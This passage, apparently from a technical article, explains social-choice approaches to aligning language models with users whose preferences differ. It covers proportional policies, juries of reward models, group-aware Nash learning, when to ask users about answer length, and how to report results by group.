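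Their method starts from the lowest win rate u_i that answer i has against any other answer. Everyone whose favourite is answer i will vote for it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't be larger than u_i. The policy writes each answer in proportion to this upper limit:

π(i) = u_i / Σ u_j.

Suppose a third of users like long summaries best, a third short ones and a third medium ones. The first two groups put medium second, and the third group is evenly split on which of the other two comes second. The medium summary's lowest win rate against another length is 2/3, and the lowest for each of the others is 1/3. The policy therefore writes medium summaries half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, although each length is the favorite of a third of users.

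Anonymous comparisons don't determine the true shares, so some error of this kind is unavoidable. The method guarantees that each favourite gets at least 1/Σu_j of its fair share, which is 75% here. It also prevents a group with share w from pushing its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues assume that people rank answers without errors. With only two answers, the method's policy gives each answer a probability equal to its win rate, so in the noisy 60/40 example p would be 0.536, not 0.6. People who like brevity almost never vote against their own preference, but the others vote against theirs 12% of the time, and the method counts those mistaken votes as support for the short answer.

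The best evidence from real people comes from an experiment in which the researchers sampled comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, the film their method treated worst got about 49% of its fair share, whereas ordinary RLHF and Nash learning gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen. But their method had a lower win rate against a randomly chosen film, 60% compared with 78% for RLHF.

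In the language model experiments, GPT-4.1 simulated the users. When groups differed in preferred style, the lowest share of fair treatment rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50, while the win rate against the starting model fell from 84.8% to 84.0%. But when groups differed in preferred expertise, the lowest share rose by 0.01.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every group some fraction of its share and also always choose an answer that beats every other in a majority vote. They add a setting that moves the policy gradually between the two principles. The proportional rule also counts only first choices, so it gives the same weight to someone who is nearly indifferent as to someone who can't stand the alternative, and it reserves some probability for an answer that 2% of people love and everyone else finds useless.

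### A jury of personal rewards

A developer who has fitted personal reward models can use them to choose an answer each time a prompt arrives. In the method Freedman proposed in 2026, a language model writes several different answers, each model in a sample of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. This requires no further training of the policy, but every prompt needs several answers and a full set of rankings.

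A jury of six reward models that favour detail and four that favour brevity would choose the long answer under any majority rule, so p = 1. With more than two candidates, the result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose the language model adds a slightly worse copy of the short answer, which all ten jurors rank just below the original. The long answer still beats each short answer by six to four, so its average win rate is 60%. The original short answer loses to the long one by six to four but beats its copy by ten to zero, so its average is 70%. The Borda count picks the answer with the highest average win rate, so adding the copy changes the winner from the long answer to the original short one.

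Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models routinely produce such near-copies, including versions that differ only in wording or verbosity. Pooled rewards have the same weakness because they approximately follow the Borda count. Freedman uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes. Near-copies don't affect its outcome. In the example, the long answer has six of the ten first choices and wins immediately.

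In Freedman's experiment with simulated annotators from different centuries, both the voting rule and the mix of jurors could change the outcome substantially. The experiment wasn't about length.

A jury's guarantees depend on its voting rule, and under majority rule the same 40% can lose on length every time. Freedman suggests that a varied jury may also be harder for a policy to exploit, since an answer would have to exploit errors in many reward models at once. But the jurors share the same few reward functions, so an error in all of those functions affects every juror. If length bias is such an error, a varied jury would not help against it.

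### Different answers for known groups

One model can still give different people different answers if it has information about them, such as a saved instruction or an account setting. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. The developer lists the groups in advance, such as people on phones and people who have asked for short answers, and a user can belong to more than one.

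The problem is hard because the groups overlap. Ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations of memberships, most of which would have too few votes for separate training. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, keeps one set of answer probabilities for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the sets for that user's groups, then updates them after the user makes one comparison.

GLHF guarantees that, in every group at once, no fixed mixture of answers beats the policy by more than a small error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of votes from that group. By the same inequality as before, the policy's distortion in each group approaches a limit of D, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. Ordinary Nash learning gives this guarantee only for the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL limit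 allows the policy to give that answer, the distortion approaches 1.

The benefit of GLHF depends on which groups the developer knows. If group membership reveals who likes detail, GLHF can give both kinds of user the answer they prefer. If the groups are countries that each have the same 60/40 mix, GLHF gives everyone the long answer, as Nash learning does.

Brodkey and colleagues used real people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A second study covered six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings.

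GLHF requires the user's group membership for every answer, which excludes anonymous users and raises privacy concerns when the groups are based on sensitive traits. Its guarantee also applies to group averages, so it does not protect users whose tastes differ from the rest of their groups.

### The two groups under each rule

The table applies the rules to the 60/40 example, with each group's less-liked answer as zero.

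| Rule | Chance of a long answer, p | Average utility, users who like detail | Average utility, users who like brevity | Average utility, everyone | Requests that get the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.60 | 40% |
| Max-min, zero at the short answer | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.60 | 40% |
| Max-min, zero at the less-liked answer | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 53% |
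| Worst group's DPO loss, even starting odds | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 50% |
| Nash learning, or a jury with majority rule | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 60% |
| Proportional to user shares | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 52% |
| Proportional method applied to the noisy votes | 0.54 | 1.07 | 1.86 | 1.39 | 51% |
| Separate answers for known groups | 1 or 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.80 | 100% |

Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning, maximises the product of users' utilities. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) mentions it alongside the average and worst-off rules as an established objective for policies. With the table's zero point for utility, it gives p = 0.6, the same as proportionality, but this result depends on the zero point, as it does for max-min.

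### When to ask instead of randomising

The intermediate values of p describe a policy's behaviour over many requests, but a user reads one answer at a time. With p = 0.6, someone who likes detail gets the short answer 40% of the time, for no reason they can see. The equal utilities of 1.33 under max-min are also averages, and in any one exchange a user who likes brevity gets a utility of either 4 or 0.

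Randomly assigning each user a fixed answer length would make the model predictable, but 40% of the people who like detail would then always get short answers. Randomising makes more sense for film recommendations, where variety is useful in itself, than for answer length, which users can specify.

The developer can estimate the value of asking users about length. In the table, the best single answer gives an average utility of 1.60, while giving everyone their preferred answer raises it to 2.80. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the annoyance reduces the user's utility by less than 1.2, and saving the reply lets one question serve later requests too. If everyone's preferences were a tenth as strong, the question would be worth only 0.12. A saved reply should remain a default that the user can override, because the length people want varies from one conversation to the next.

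Offering both versions can take even less effort. The model can give the short answer first, with an option to expand it. This barely inconveniences people who like brevity, and those who like detail only have to click once. It works well for the necklace question, where the short answer can open the long one. It works less well for spoken answers, or for a document that the user will send to someone else.

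People often accept more than one answer, as Chua and colleagues found, so in many cases neither is necessary. A developer who asks annotators which answers are acceptable, as well as which they prefer, can have the model ask for clarification only when many people would reject its default answer. Automatic tests may penalise this behaviour, since language-model judges tend to give lower scores to answers that ask for clarification.

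### Reporting results by group

An overall win rate can hide the fact that training has made one group worse off. Chakraborty and colleagues' pooled policy won 55.1% of comparisons for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. Weighting these rates by the ten-to-one ratio in its training data gives 54.2% overall, which looks like an improvement for everyone.

Matching the overall distribution of preferences is no safer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two groups of equal size, one that chooses an option 80% of the time and another that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still predicts the correct overall share of 50%.

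A developer should state which population the results are meant to represent, and choose the user groups before looking at the outcomes. For response length, groups based on taste are likely to be more informative than groups based on age or nationality. If an algorithm found the groups by clustering votes, the test should use votes that weren't used in the clustering. Otherwise the groups will look more coherent than they are.

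A useful report would give each group's size, its share of the population, the average length of the answers it received, and its win rate against the starting model. With ratings, the report could also give each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. In the 60/40 example, always writing the long answer has a distortion of 1.33 overall, 1 for the users who like detail, and infinity for those who like brevity, because they get zero out of a possible 4.

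The report should also state whether the users were real or simulated. The film and coffee results come from real people's ratings, but the mean-utility, max-min and proportional methods were used to train language models only for simulated users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between these training methods and social choice theory as preprint-level work rather than settled practice. Simulated groups usually have clear and stable tastes, so results for real users could be considerably weaker.

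Results for small groups have wide margins of error, and splitting a group by age or gender makes them wider. A developer can collect more votes from the groups with the least reliable results. *Who Should We Listen to More?* divides a limited labelling budget according to how much additional feedback would improve the training data for each kind of user.
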